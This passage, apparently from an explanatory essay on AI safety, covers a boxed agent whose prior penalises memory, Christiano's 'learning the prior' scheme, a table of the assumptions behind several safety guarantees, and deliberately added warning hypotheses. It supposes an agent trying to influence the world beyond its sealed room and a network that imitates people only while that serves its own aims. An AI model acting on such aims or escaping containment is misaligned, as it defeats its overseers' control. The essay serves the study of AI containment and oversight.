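Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a milder limit, on how quickly running time and memory grow with the number of steps. A world that takes $10^{120}$ operations per step still qualifies if that number stays fixed. So the limit is less likely to exclude the real universe, but it also may not exclude a simulated universe with malign agents in it.

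In 2020 Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed a boxed agent whose prior gives less weight to world models that use more memory. A human operator sits with the computer in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. The agent maximises only the reward within the episode, so it has no reason to influence the outside world unless it believes a false model in which outside events affect that reward. Such a model presumably needs more memory, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. If every sufficiently accurate model of that kind does, and the penalty on memory is strong enough, the agent eventually stops using them.

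The result concerns the long run, so it doesn't show that the agent is safe early on. The assumption about memory is also open to doubt. The operator's conversation depends on experience from outside the room, so the most compact way to predict it might be to model some of the outside world.

### Learning the prior from people

Paul Christiano's worry that a neural network's prior is worse than a person's led him to propose, in 2020, that people supply a better one. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains the scheme and its difficulties. The system searches for a set of background assumptions, $Z$, that maximises

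$$\log P(Z)+\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,Z).$$

People judge how plausible a hypothesis $Z$ is, and how probable each known answer $y_i$ to a question $x_i$ would be if $Z$ were true. Other networks learn to imitate these judgements, since people can't make enough of them. People then use the best $Z$ to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to answer the rest as they would. The network only has to interpolate between human answers to similar questions, and people decide how to generalise to unfamiliar ones.

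Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. The hypotheses "huskies look like wolves" and "huskies are the dogs on snow" might explain the labels equally well, with a loss of 50 bits each. If people give the first a prior penalty of 5 bits and the second a penalty of 15, the scheme chooses the first because its total is lower, at 55 bits against 65. People who use the first hypothesis will recognise a husky on grass, while a network trained directly on the labels might not.

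A short $Z$ would limit the system to what people can do with a few pages of notes. To compete with an ordinary network, $Z$ might have to be as large as a library, and nobody could judge whether all of it was true. If each of 10,000 independent statements is 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that they are all true is only about 1 in 22,000.

Real statements aren't independent, and Geoffrey Irving argued that their connections are hard to untangle. A language model can turn "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" into "Ripe tomatoes are usually red" through many small changes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, so the sequence has no natural division into independent groups. Samuel Bowman and colleagues produced sequences like this, including one in which "i can't do it" came directly before "i can do it". Any $Z$ that asserted both would have probability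 zero.

Judgements about a few statements at a time may not determine the probability that all the statements are true together. Suppose someone rolls a four-sided die, and take the statements "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Each is true half the time, any two are true together a quarter of the time, and all three are true together a quarter of the time. If "2 or 3" replaces the last statement, the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three can never be true together. Someone defending a false $Z$ could therefore cite the pairs and leave out the probability of all three.

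Christiano first imagined that one network could summarise a huge $Z$ for people, but he later came to think that $Z$ must reflect the structure of the network people are trying to replace. Irving reached a similar conclusion. The scheme would then depend on people understanding the inside of a network, which is already the goal of interpretability research. Rohin Shah added that a network with aims of its own might imitate people only while this served those aims.

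The scheme also relies on people having good priors. Their priors about dogs probably are good, but the two learners who disagreed about the dangerous act could both have been sensible people.

### What the guarantees assume

| Proposal | What needs enough prior weight | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian learner | A partial hypothesis that is true of the world | The regret bound doesn't apply |
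| Pessimistic agent | The true world, and a copy of it in which the new event ends all reward | The agent may cause the event |
| Imitator | The demonstrator's policy | The imitator may act when it should have asked |
| Posterior harm bound | The true theory | The guardrail may permit a harmful act |
| Scientist AI | Nothing, because the posterior defines what counts as dangerous | An honest predictor repeats the posterior's mistakes |
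| Boxed agent | The true model of the room, which must need less memory than its harmful rivals | The agent may try to influence the outside world |
| Learning the prior | Background assumptions that lead people to the right answers | The network copies people's errors |

Most of the theorems assume that the true theory is among those considered, but the mechanisms behind them can often work without it. The harm bound holds as long as some theory the guardrail considers puts the risk at least as high as it really is, even if that theory is otherwise false. Likewise, the pessimistic agent avoids an act if any of its leading models predicts a bad enough outcome.

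Designers could therefore add a warning hypothesis on purpose, which makes the same predictions as the rest of the prior until the agent performs a certain act and predicts disaster afterwards. If it starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it keeps exactly that probability until the act, so a pessimistic agent with $\beta$ above 0.999 will always take it into account. Adding it makes the agent's predictions worse by at most 0.0014 bits in total, by the bound for mixtures. This protection doesn't require the true world to be in the class. But the designers have to think of the dangerous act in advance, and if they add a warning for every new act, the agent will never try anything new without asking.
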